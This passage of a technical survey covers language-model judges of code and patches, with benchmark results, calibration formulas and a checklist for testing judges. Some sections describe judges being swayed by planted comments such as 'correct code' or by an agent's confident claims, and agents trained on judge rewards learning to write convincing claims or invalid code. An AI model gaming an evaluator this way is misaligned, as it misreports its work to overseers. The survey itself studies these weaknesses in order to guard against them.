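The bug detection rates overstate the judges' ability, because the judges also rejected many harmless rewrites. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected more than half of the Python functions whether or not the edit introduced a bug. GPT-4-turbo's results do show that it can detect bugs, but the test used functions it had already accepted, which may have been easier than average for it to judge. One-symbol edits also differ from the mistakes models make when they write code, such as ignoring part of the description.

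The rewrite results may overstate how much appearance matters, because the experiment had no control. If GPT-4-turbo accepted each of these functions on 85 percent of readings, it would reject 15 percent of them on a second reading even if the code were unchanged. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should remove most of the randomness from its answers, does not rule this out. In the contest that Amin and colleagues studied, participants resubmitted identical code 17 times, and the judges' scores still changed between the two submissions at temperature zero.

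For their own version of the test, Amin and colleagues took 134 accepted programs in C, C++ and Java and made 348 copies with one injected bug each. As a control, they made another 207 copies with a harmless edit, either an added comment or `++i` in place of `i++` in a loop header. The table shows how often the judge's estimated chance of acceptance fell by more than 5 percentage points. It covers only programs whose original the judge had given at least a 50 percent chance.

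| Judge | Score fell after an injected bug | Score fell after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 113 of 144 (78%) | 11 of 92 (12%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 225 of 296 (76%) | 27 of 180 (15%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 137 of 200 (69%) | 1 of 129 (1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 of 287 (56%) | 14 of 179 (8%) |

GPT-5.2 has the fewest cases because it had scored 75 of the 134 accepted programs below 50 percent.

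All four judges responded far more to bugs than to harmless edits, and more to obvious bugs than to subtle ones. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign lowered their average scores by 0.67 to 0.87. The subtlest bug stored a number in a smaller integer type, which fails only when the value grows too large. It lowered Gemini's average score by 0.22 and the other judges' by 0.40 to 0.45. The researchers could not run the contest's hidden tests on the edited programs to confirm that each injected bug caused a failure. Some may have been harmless, so the true detection rates are probably a little higher.

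A judge can do well on this test and still be inaccurate on real submissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the weakest of the four at telling accepted submissions from rejected ones, yet harmless edits almost never changed its judgment, and it detected more injected bugs than Gemini did. An injected bug is a local fault in an otherwise sound program, while a real submission may use an algorithm that is wrong or too slow. Detecting those problems takes a different kind of analysis.

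### Verdicts compared with log-probabilities

*Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It compares two ways of scoring code from HumanEval-X without a reference solution. In the first, a model reads the task and the code and gives an explicit quality score. The second uses the score described earlier, the log-probability of the code given the task.

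The explicit judges, especially the larger ones, did well on model-generated code but failed to distinguish correct solutions from minimally mutated copies. Log-probability did worse on model-generated code but consistently scored the original solution higher than its mutant.

The mathematics of log-probability explains its half of this result. Take a program $c$ of $n$ tokens and a mutant $c'$ that differs only in token $k$. With $s$ for the average log-probability and $d$ for the description, the difference between their scores is

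$$s(c) - s(c') = \frac{1}{n}\left[\log\frac{p(c_k \mid d, c_{<k})}{p(c'_k \mid d, c_{<k})} + \sum_{j>k}\log\frac{p(c_j \mid d, c_{<j})}{p(c_j \mid d, c'_{<j})}\right]$$

where $c_{<k}$ stands for all the tokens before the $k$th. Everything before the edit cancels, so only the edit and its effect on later tokens remain. If the model gives `>` a probability of 0.6 and `!=` a probability of 0.02, the first term is log 30, or 3.4. In a program of 40 tokens, that changes the average by 0.085. This is enough to put the original above its mutant, but two correct programs in different styles can easily differ by more. The method therefore works when the two programs are otherwise identical and struggles when they are not.

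Comparing original code with a mutant has limited practical value, because someone who already knows which is which doesn't need a judge. When there is only one candidate, there is no second version in the same style to cancel the effect of style on the judgment.

The other half of the result is harder to reconcile with the findings of Crupi and Amin. Coarse scores could explain some of the difference. A judge that grades from 1 to 5 may give a correct program and its mutant the same grade, which counts as a failure in a pairwise comparison even if the judge is slightly less confident that the mutant is correct. Crupi and colleagues counted a success whenever the judge called the mutant wrong, and their judges often did.

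Familiarity may also matter, since the HumanEval solutions have been public for years and a model may mistake a nearly identical copy for the familiar version. The contest programs that Amin and colleagues used were never public. They also used recent models as judges, while using log-probabilities usually limits a study to open models. The three designs differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right, but the evidence is strong enough to rule out a general claim that judges cannot detect small bugs.

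### Names, comments and claims about the author

Crupi and colleagues started with functions that the judges had already accepted, so a rewrite could only change a verdict from accept to reject. To test whether surface changes can also lead a judge to accept a program, an experiment has to include wrong programs and programs that the judge had rejected.

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model judges on human-written solutions to AtCoder beginner contests. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution, and removed all comments. They then made six changes that don't affect a program's behaviour. The judges, models from 2024 and early 2025, saw only the problem description and the code, and reasoned step by step before giving a verdict.

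The table gives results for Python. Each cell shows the percentage of correct programs that the judge accepted, followed by the percentage of wrong programs that it accepted.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 36.9 | 64.2 / 19.3 | 49.0 / 16.5 |
| A comment that reads "correct code" | 92.2 / 49.0 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 83.3 / 41.9 |
| A comment that claims an expert author | 84.6 / 39.2 | 63.2 / 18.7 | 46.2 / 16.5 |
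| A comment that claims a beginner author | 79.6 / 29.0 | 53.2 / 13.2 | 49.5 / 15.1 |
| Comments that describe the task wrongly | 60.5 / 17.5 | 48.7 / 14.5 | 24.5 / 7.0 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3 / 44.6 | 73.0 / 31.0 | 50.0 / 18.1 |
| One function that the program never uses | 77.7 / 32.8 | 60.7 / 19.8 | 44.4 / 17.2 |

Most of these changes affect how readily the judge accepts code much more than how well it separates correct from wrong code. With the comment "correct code", Llama accepted far more of both correct and wrong code, and its balanced accuracy rose from 66 to 71 percent, while GPT-4o's fell from 74 to 72 percent.

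The shift is most harmful when the judge compares generators. Suppose two generators are each right half the time, but only one adds the comment "correct code" to its programs. At the rates above, Llama would accept 33 percent of the programs without the comment and 63 percent of those with it. Text in a submission can sway a judge whether or not its author intended it to.

Wrong descriptions of the task had the largest negative effect. In Java, they cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs from 86.5 to 59.8 percent. This reaction is partly reasonable, because a comment about a different task is some evidence that the program belongs to that task, and a human reviewer might hesitate too. But the judge could have checked the comment against the code. Larger models were no less affected. The wrong descriptions shifted GPT-4o's results by 20.8 points on average and those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini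 by 16.1.

Random names can make a judge more lenient, which is stranger because people find such names harder to read. Moon and colleagues varied the length of the names with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. Single letters made it slightly stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and longer names had a stronger effect.

Adding several unused functions had a similar effect. A single function made little consistent difference, but with eight, Gemini accepted 89 percent of correct Python programs instead of 80, and 53 percent of wrong ones instead of 37. The eight functions also made the programs about six times as long, so the judge may have been responding to length alone.

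Asking the judge to write test cases and check the code against them helped somewhat. For Gemini on Python, it cut the average shift on wrong programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but it also lowered accuracy on unchanged programs from 71.6 to 66.8 percent.

Later models may have the same trouble setting a standard. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked programs better than they graded them, and that their grades were too low overall. Letting DeepSeek work in several steps with tools improved its ranking on a harder subset but made its grades less accurate.

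### Notes in the prompt

The text around the code can have the same effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues took pairs of programs from CodeJudgeBench and, without changing the code, added a short note about each program to the prompt. The first program always got the favourable note. They showed each pair in both orders, so the favourable note went with the correct program in one order and the wrong program in the other. The accuracies below are for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, on newly written code.

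| Favourable note on the first program | Correct program first | Wrong program first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| A refined revision, edited for clarity and correctness | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| A confident, constructive tone | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Detailed step-by-step reasoning | 74.4% | 69.8% |
| In line with a standard expert handbook | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Rich formatting and engaging trivia | 64.0% | 79.8% |
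| 90 percent of developers preferred this style | 61.3% | 76.0% |

The "refined" note raised accuracy by 9 points when it was on the correct program and lowered it by 10 when it was on the wrong one. On the hardest pairs, the gain was about 15 points and the loss about 14. But the average of the two columns stayed within one point of its original value for every note except the last, so reporting only the average would make the notes seem to have little effect.

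Some of the notes made the judge less likely to favor the program they praised. The popularity note had this effect when the correct program came first, and the trivia note had it whichever program came first. A team therefore can't predict which way a judge will be biased from what would impress a person.

A general-purpose Qwen judge in this study gave no usable answer for more than half of its inputs. If that judge is Qwen3-4B, an accuracy of 67.5 percent is possible only if it excludes the unusable answers, and each row of these figures may then cover a different set of pairs. The note about trivia also hurt a larger judge, a GPT model, cutting its accuracy from 77.5 to 62.5 percent in the related task of choosing the correct unit test.

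Leaving information out of the prompt can do more harm than adding a misleading note. In an earlier run of their study, Amin and colleagues gave the judges an identifier for each problem instead of the problem statement. Adding the statement raised the ROC-AUC by 0.13 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.30 (GPT-5.2). GPT-5.2's earlier ROC-AUC must have been about 0.53, close to guessing. A software fault that drops the problem statement could go unnoticed, because the judges still return scores that look normal.

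### A model's own code and human code

Many teams use the same model to write and judge code, so a model that favored its own code would receive inflated scores. Crupi and colleagues tested for this preference with the bias coefficient described earlier, which is positive when a judge is too generous. On Java, GPT-4-turbo's coefficient was 0.41 for its own functions and between 0.19 and 0.35 for those of the other seven models. The difference was statistically significant, but they rated the effect as negligible. The other judges showed no preference for their own code.

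The coefficient may hide part of the effect because it depends on how good the generator is. For a generator with pass rate $p$, it equals

$$(1-p)\,\text{FPR} - p\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

which falls as $p$ rises. If GPT-4-turbo wrote more correct code than the other models, as seems likely, an impartial judge would have had a lower coefficient for its functions, not the highest.

A model may prefer its own code without recognizing its own style. If it misreads a description when writing the code, it may misread it the same way when judging, so the wrong program looks right. The results from Zhao and colleagues fit this explanation. Adding a note that the first program came from Qwen3-4B's own model family changed the model's accuracy by less than two points in either order. Hiding the author's name may therefore do little, but a judge from another family might not share the misunderstanding.

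Judges may still miss the most plausible mistakes. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), Gu and colleagues studied wrong programs that a model is fairly likely to write and that pass weak checks, such as compiling. Models of the time often classified these programs as correct, and often predicted the output that a correct program would give. Programs that confused the model that wrote them confused other models about as much.

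Judges given time to reason have since done better, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did on the contest programs. In Dong's audit study, though, judges still missed many subtle bugs.

Crupi and colleagues also found that judges underrate human-written code. Their five more reliable judges had an average coefficient of -0.45 on the human-written Java functions, while the averages for model-written code were all positive. Much of this contrast comes from how the coefficient is calculated. Every human-written function in the study passes its tests, so $p$ is 1 and the coefficient cannot be above zero.

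A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. GPT-4-turbo accepted 53 percent of the correct human-written functions in Java, and the published rates imply that it accepted roughly 80 percent of the correct model-written ones. A gap therefore remains. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model, but the gap may instead come from a difference in the problems. The human-written functions cover every problem in the benchmark, while the correct model-written ones come mostly from problems that models could solve. Testing the suggestion would require comparing human and model solutions to the same problems.

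### A routine for checking a judge

These experiments suggest checks that a team can run before relying on a judge. The checks require candidates with trustworthy test results, ideally a few hundred, from every generator whose code the judge will assess. If people will also submit code, the sample should include theirs.

1. **Repeat the reading.** Judge every candidate twice with the same prompt, in separate sessions. The share of verdicts that change is the judge's noise, and every later result has to exceed it to mean anything.
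2. **Rewrite without changing behaviour.** Rename variables, reorder independent statements and swap equivalent loops, in both correct and wrong candidates. Run the tests again to confirm that the results are the same. Count changes from "correct" to "wrong" separately from changes the other way, because they can cancel out.
3. **Inject bugs.** Make one small edit to each correct candidate and keep the versions that fail a test. Include subtle faults, such as a wrong boundary, as well as obvious ones. Report the detection rate next to the share of harmless rewrites that the judge rejected.
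4. **Change the comments.** Judge the same code with and without its comments, and with any information about the author removed.
5. **Swap the order.** For pairwise judging, show each pair both ways round and count how often the choice changes.
6. **Remove the description.** Scores should get much worse. If they don't, the judge is relying on appearance, or the description never reached it.
7. **Split the results.** Calculate the true and false positive rates for each generator and each programming language separately.

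Differences measured on small samples can be due to chance. If a judge changes its verdict on 8 percent of 200 candidates when it judges them again unchanged, and on 14 percent after a rewrite, the increase could still be chance. Similarly, if a judge with a false positive rate near 20 percent is tested on 100 wrong programs from each of two generators, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points between its false positive rates for the two generators could be chance.

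*DevBench* takes some of these precautions. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, comes from a different provider than any of the models under test, does not see which model wrote an answer, and scores each answer separately, which avoids order effects. The judge's rank correlation with the average human score was 0.81 overall, but it varied by language, from 0.74 for C# to 0.87 for Python.

The results of checking a judge hold only for the model and prompt the team tested. Amin and colleagues requested `deepseek-reasoner` from one provider and found that the service was running `deepseek-v4-flash`. A team should therefore store the model name the provider returns alongside each verdict, and repeat the checks when the name changes.

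## Judging changes to whole repositories

Coding agents mostly change existing projects, so the candidate is often a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, usually with three unchanged lines around each edit. The description is an issue report. The reference is either the developers' patch or the tests they wrote for it, which a judge can read as text. Papers on patches often call the judge a verifier or a critic.

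Suppose an issue reports that a game's results page crashes when all players have the same score. An agent submits this patch:

```diff
 def second_largest(nums):
     distinct = sorted(set(nums))
-    return distinct[-2]
+    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) > 1 else None
```

The function is now correct. But if the results page, in a file the patch doesn't show, computes `max(scores) - second_largest(scores)`, it will still crash, because Python can't subtract None from a number.

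Missing evidence of this kind is a bigger problem than patch length. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) report that the developers' patches in SWE-bench Verified change a median of seven lines in one file. A patch resolves a task in this benchmark only if it passes every designated test, including older tests that must keep passing.

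### Reading the tests as text

Tests specify precisely what the code must do, even when nobody can run them. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, read the hidden tests of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 Python tasks. Each prompt contained one test and the patch, expanded to show every changed function in full. The model predicted whether the test would pass and gave its confidence. A low-confidence prediction on a long test counted as a fail, and the patch counted as correct only if every test counted as a pass.

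On patches from one agent, the critic's predictions for individual tests had an F1 score of 91.6 percent. But about 85 percent of the tests passed, so always answering "pass" would have an F1 score of 91.9 percent. The critic recognised only about one failing test in ten. If its errors were independent across tests, it would catch 41 percent of the patches that fail five tests and 10 percent of those that fail one.

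For whole patches, the paper reports an F1 of 82.1 percent with the tests read one at a time and 59.1 percent with the developers' patch as the reference. This comparison is misleading. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that 69 percent of the patches were correct in the first case and only 31 percent in the second. A judge that accepted everything would score 81.6 and 47.7. The acceptance rates implied by the same figures put the methods in a different order:

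| Shown with the patch | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| All the tests at once | 99% | 94% | 52% |
| Tests one at a time | 95% | 82% | 57% |
| Developers' patch | 81% | 42% | 69% |

The developers' patch seems to have helped most, although the labels evidently differ between rows, so the rates aren't fully comparable either.

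Predicting test results can work better when the model is trained for it. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a judge that writes a structured test report without running anything. When it chose among eight attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks resolved rose from 55.0 to 68.2 percent. Two older verifiers reached 59.4 and 59.6 percent on the same attempts.

### Learning from records of agents' work

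An agent leaves a record of its thoughts, the commands it ran and what they printed. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of successful and failed attempts. The model reads the issue, the record and the final patch, and predicts YES or NO. Its score is

$$s = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

The project's agent resolved 34.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, and 42.8 percent when the verifier chose among 26 attempts. Always choosing a correct attempt when there was one would have raised that to 64.4 percent.

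*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) scaled up this design, with up to 100,000 training records from Qwen and Claude agents. Choosing among 32 attempts, its judge raised the share of tasks resolved from 51.6 to 62.0 percent for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0 to 74.6 percent for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Part of the improvement came from reading longer records. Expanding the judge's context from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens let it score all the records instead of only 12.5 percent, and the share of tasks resolved rose from 67.4 to 74.4 percent.

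Training labels can also come from what happens after an agent hands over its work. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) bases its labels on whether the agent's code survives in the project, which gave more precise supervision than whether the developers merged the change.

### Letting the judge search the repository

A judge can also look for the missing evidence itself. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that reads the issue and the developers' patch, then writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break. A sub-agent searches the files with read-only tools to answer each question. The judge then reads the candidate patch alongside the answers and gives a verdict. In the example above, a search for `second_largest` would turn up the subtraction on the results page.

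The judge is a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Its training examples come from 3,700 issues, and Zeng and colleagues kept only the examples in which a teacher model's verdict matched the test result. The table gives each judge's ROC-AUC on two benchmarks.

| Judge | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | 0.810 | 0.721 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.759 | 0.595 |
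| Kimi-K2.5, prompted | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| DeepSWE Verifier, trained | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| R2E-Gym's verifier, trained | 0.643 | 0.551 |

Searching the repository may not explain the whole lead, because Dockerless also uses the developers' patch, which R2E-Gym's verifier was not designed to read.

Dockerless leaves the final verdict to the model. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) instead uses fixed rules to decide when the collected evidence is enough for a verdict. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) has an agent fill in a template with its premises, a trace of each test and a conclusion about whether two patches would give the same test results. The template makes it harder for the agent to state a conclusion without showing its steps.

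### Combining several prompts

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, average the scores from several prompts. Their system, SWE-Judge, has five strategies:

- grade the candidate directly
- grade it, then recheck the reasons
- compare its behaviour with the reference
- write tests and predict whether it passes them
- list the reference's essential properties and look for them in the candidate

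SWE-Judge uses ten labelled examples to choose a combination of strategies for each dataset. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, it had a Kendall's tau of 0.775 on 189 patches from program-repair tools, compared with 0.421 for ICE-Score. Averaging all the strategies instead of choosing a combination gave 0.610.

Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients were also 0.775, so SWE-Judge seems to have given only yes-or-no verdicts on this dataset. The labels came from developers' assessments, not tests, and the study did not include issues that require searching a whole repository.

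### Writing a rubric from the repository

A rubric divides the question of whether a patch is correct into smaller ones. In the method of Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, an agent explores the repository before it has seen any candidate and writes a list of criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. Another model then reads the issue, the patch and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$). The score is

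$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A short rubric for the example might be:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| `second_largest` no longer crashes when all values are equal | 3 | Yes |
| The results page handles a missing second score | 3 | No |
| The patch changes nothing unrelated | 1 | Yes |

The patch scores 4/7, or 0.57. The grading model can't open the results page, but its input includes a rubric that lists the page as important and a patch that doesn't change the page.

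Raghavendra and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rubrics and GPT-5 to grade attempts against them. Using these grades to choose among 16 attempts raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.6 to 40.6 percent and Qwen3-Coder-30B's from 39.6 to 54.2 percent. When Claude wrote the rubrics from the issue alone, the scores were 4.0 and 1.4 points lower, respectively.

Exploring the repository makes criteria more specific, which can also make them too strict. For example, one rubric requires a new method called `visit_Compare` in a particular class. This is easy to grade, but a correct patch might solve the problem without that method.

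Gerek and colleagues therefore told the rubric writer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to include only criteria that any correct implementation could meet. GPT-5.4 graded 7,291 patches whose test results were known, from 15 systems. For the 400 tasks that had both resolved and unresolved patches, the ROC-AUC within each task averaged 0.826. The grades separated resolved from unresolved patches perfectly for 109 tasks and no better than chance for 35. Raghavendra and colleagues report 0.886, but they apparently pooled all tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

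The rubrics still favoured patches that resembled the developers' own. The average ROC-AUC was 0.872 when the resolved patches were written like the developers' patch and 0.763 when they were written differently. The model that wrote the rubrics was not given the developers' patch, but it may have memorised it in training, since the benchmark is public. Even the developers' patches scored only 0.814 on average, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5.

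Writing a new rubric changes a patch's score much more than grading it again with the same rubric. The standard deviation was 0.08 with new rubrics and 0.02 with the same one. Scores for two patches are therefore comparable only if they come from the same rubric.

Individual errors can be large. Four patches for one task in the web framework Django made effectively the same change, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. A patch for Astropy, an astronomy library, scored 0.943 although a malformed line, which an ordinary syntax checker would have found, stopped the package from loading.

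### The patch or the agent's account of it

An agent's record often ends with a claim that the fix works. A judge that believes such claims will approve wrong patches from confident agents. R2E-Gym tested this by training its verifier on different parts of the record:

| Input besides the issue | Accuracy of verdicts | Tasks resolved, best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
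| Patch and record without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The paper concludes that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts. The accuracies support this, since removing the thoughts lowers accuracy nearly as much as removing the whole record. But the selection results suggest that the rest of the record matters more, since it adds 3.8 points and the thoughts add 1.4. The rest of the record includes the output of commands the agent ran, possibly including tests, so the verifier can benefit from code the agent ran even though it runs none itself.

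R2E-Gym also looked at which passages received the most attention from the verifier when it approved a wrong patch for SymPy, a mathematics library. The top two were the agent's statements that it had handled edge cases and that the fix worked. High attention to a passage doesn't prove that it caused the verdict, but one would expect this mistake from a judge that relies on such claims.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this effect more directly by randomizing whether a prompted judge saw the agent's final message along with its patch. The message did not make any of three judges detectably more likely to accept failed patches. The two results are compatible because R2E-Gym's verifier had learned from thousands of records in which confident language may have accompanied success, while Li's judges had no such training and saw only one message.

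Showing the judge the full record can be worth the risk when it is choosing among finished attempts. The risk is greater when the judge's score is used as a training reward, because the agent could learn to write more convincing claims instead of better patches. Raghavendra and colleagues show the judge only the patch, partly to prevent this.

### Reading and running compared

Several studies compare how well an execution-free judge and an execution-based method choose among the same attempts. The execution-based methods run tests that a model wrote, because the benchmark's hidden tests would not be available in practice. All figures are percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved.

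| Study and agent | Attempts | One attempt | Judge | Generated tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym, own 32B agent | 26 | 34.4 | 42.8 | 43.7 | 51.0 |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0 | 74.6 | 67.6 | not reported |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6 | 40.6 | 33.6 | not reported |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6 | 54.2 | 49.0 | not reported |

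The newer judges beat generated tests, but this doesn't mean that reading code is better than running good tests. Many of the tests in R2E-Gym did not reproduce the bug or failed even on the correct patch. For most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best wrong ones. Raghavendra and colleagues also spent less on rubrics, about 29 cents per task to write one and grade 16 attempts, compared with 52 cents for generated tests.

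R2E-Gym's combination works because the two methods fail differently. The verifier first makes a shortlist. Patches that break the project's existing tests drop out, and the rest are ranked by

$$s_{\text{hybrid}} = \text{number of generated tests passed} + s$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score. If two patches pass seven tests and have verifier scores of 0.9 and 0.4, they get 7.9 and 7.4. A patch that passes five tests gets at most 6. The verifier therefore only breaks ties after the shortlist, but ties are common when so few tests distinguish the patches. With the existing tests alone, the combination resolved 47.4 percent of the tasks, so the generated tests added 3.6 points. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that rubrics and generated tests worked better together than separately.

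### Judges as rewards for training agents

A judge that chooses well among attempts can still be a bad reward. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training an agent with one of them went smoothly, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed. The worse one had an ROC-AUC 0.095 lower and about three times the calibration error, which measures how far scores are from the actual share of correct patches. To calculate it, researchers sort $n$ attempts into bins $B_m$ by score and compute

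$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{share correct in } B_m - \text{average score in } B_m\big|$$

If attempts with scores around 0.9 are right only 60 percent of the time, the gap between score and accuracy in that bin is 0.3. Selection works as long as the best attempt scores highest, but training uses the score of every attempt.

Shum and colleagues then combined their judge with tests. The reward for an attempt was $1 + s$ if it passed the tests, $s$ if it failed them, and $s - 0.5$ if the agent did not finish, where $s$ is the judge's score. A passing attempt never earned less than a failing one, and the judge's score distinguished between attempts with the same outcome. The agent trained this way resolved 54.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 percent for one trained on tests alone. It also did better on four other benchmarks. An agent trained on the judge's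 score alone improved faster at first but ended up weaker than the one trained on both.

As a training reward, Dockerless worked almost as well as running the tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a 9-billion-parameter agent resolved before and after training with each reward.

| Reward | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
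| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Executed tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

On SWE-bench Pro, executed tests improved the agent by only 0.4 points, so matching them there means little. SWE-bench Multilingual is more informative because tests improved the agent by 3.6 points and Dockerless improved it by 2.3. Dockerless needs the developers' patch for every task, which is easy to get when the tasks come from a project's history.

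Zeng and colleagues also used Dockerless to choose training examples. The agent scored 60.6 percent on Verified when trained on the 4,000 records the judge ranked highest, compared with 58.8 percent when trained on all 16,000 and 58.2 percent when trained on 4,000 random records.

### Near misses from stronger agents

As agents improve, their failed patches become harder to recognise. Gerek and colleagues found that resolved patches scored higher than failed ones by an average of 0.48 for the weakest system but only 0.06 for the strongest. Li also found that, on the same task, judges that saw only patches were more likely to accept a failed one if a more capable agent had written it. This held in a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent on the same issues.

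Part of the reason is that stronger agents' failed patches come closer to being correct. Among the systems that Gerek and colleagues studied, 3.8 percent of the weakest system's failed patches passed at least some of the tests that the fix was meant to satisfy, compared with 29.8 percent of the strongest system's.

Faulty tests also contribute. On the Django task whose test requires the unexplained string "0-0-0", all 15 systems failed, yet nine of their patches met every criterion in the rubric. Conversely, another Django patch passed its tests but scored 0.083, partly because it broke a way of ordering results that the tests didn't check. Other criteria accounted for most of the low score, but some of them were wrong or required the developers' own approach.

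## How to use the scores

A judge may be accurate enough for one use but not for another. To pick the best of several candidates, it only has to score correct programs above wrong ones for the same problem. To estimate how often a generator succeeds, you also need to know the judge's error rates. Using the scores as a training reward is more demanding still, because training changes the generator, which can change those error rates.

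### Estimating a pass rate

Suppose a generator passes 40 percent of its tasks, and the judge has the true positive rate of 0.72 and false positive rate of 0.50 that Crupi and colleagues measured for GPT-4-turbo on Java. Out of 1,000 candidates, the judge accepts 288 of the 400 correct ones and 300 of the 600 wrong ones. The estimated pass rate is therefore 58.8 percent, and only 49 percent of the accepted candidates are correct.

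With $p$ for the true pass rate and $q$ for the share the judge accepts,

$$q = p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$$

and solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the example, the corrected pass rate is (0.588 − 0.50)/0.22 = 0.40. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges and shows that an uncorrected rate is too high for weak generators and too low for strong ones. For this judge, false passes and false failures cancel out at a true pass rate of 64 percent. A generator that actually passes 90 percent of its tasks would appear to pass 69.8 percent.

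The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate much less precise. Dividing by 0.22 multiplies the sampling error by about 4.5. With 1,000 judged candidates, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3 points for the share accepted and about 14 points for the corrected pass rate.

That assumes the two error rates are known exactly. In practice they come from a limited number of tested candidates. With $n$ judged candidates, and error rates measured on $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

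$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

If the error rates come from 200 tested candidates by the same generator, 80 correct and 120 wrong, the margin grows to about 33 points. But those 200 test results alone estimate the pass rate with a margin of only 7 points, so using the judge and the correction makes the estimate almost five times less precise.

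Even with a much better judge, the correction does not improve precision. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best judge in the contest study by Amin and colleagues, had rates of roughly 0.80 and 0.05. With the same numbers of candidates, its corrected estimate also has a margin of about 7 points. The formula is therefore most useful when the error rates come from an earlier set of tested candidates and still hold for new code. Lee and colleagues prove that the formula stays unbiased on a new mix of candidates if the judge's errors depend only on whether a candidate is correct. That condition often fails for judges of code, because their error rates also vary with the generator and the difficulty of the problem.

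### Pass@k makes the problem worse

Pass@$k$ needs only one success in $k$ attempts, so with a judge in place of tests, one false positive is enough. If every attempt at a problem is wrong and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

$$1 - (1 - \text{FPR})^k$$

For a false positive rate of 0.05, this is 23 percent with 5 attempts and 81 percent with 32.

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* shows how much damage such a figure can hide. It repeated an evaluation of three versions of a small Qwen model on 421 problems from HumanEval and MBPP: the base model, one trained on test results, and one trained on a judge's verdicts. Fewer than 1 percent of each version's answers were invalid Python in the original run, but about two thirds of the answers from both trained versions were invalid in the repeat. The table gives the repeat's results, with 128 attempts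 per problem.

| Model | Answers that are valid Python | Pass@128, judge | Pass@128, judge and syntax check | Pass@128, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 99.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 44.2% |
| Trained on test results | 37.0% | 95.3% | 66.3% | 30.2% |
| Trained on a judge's verdicts | 33.1% | 96.4% | 66.5% | 28.3% |

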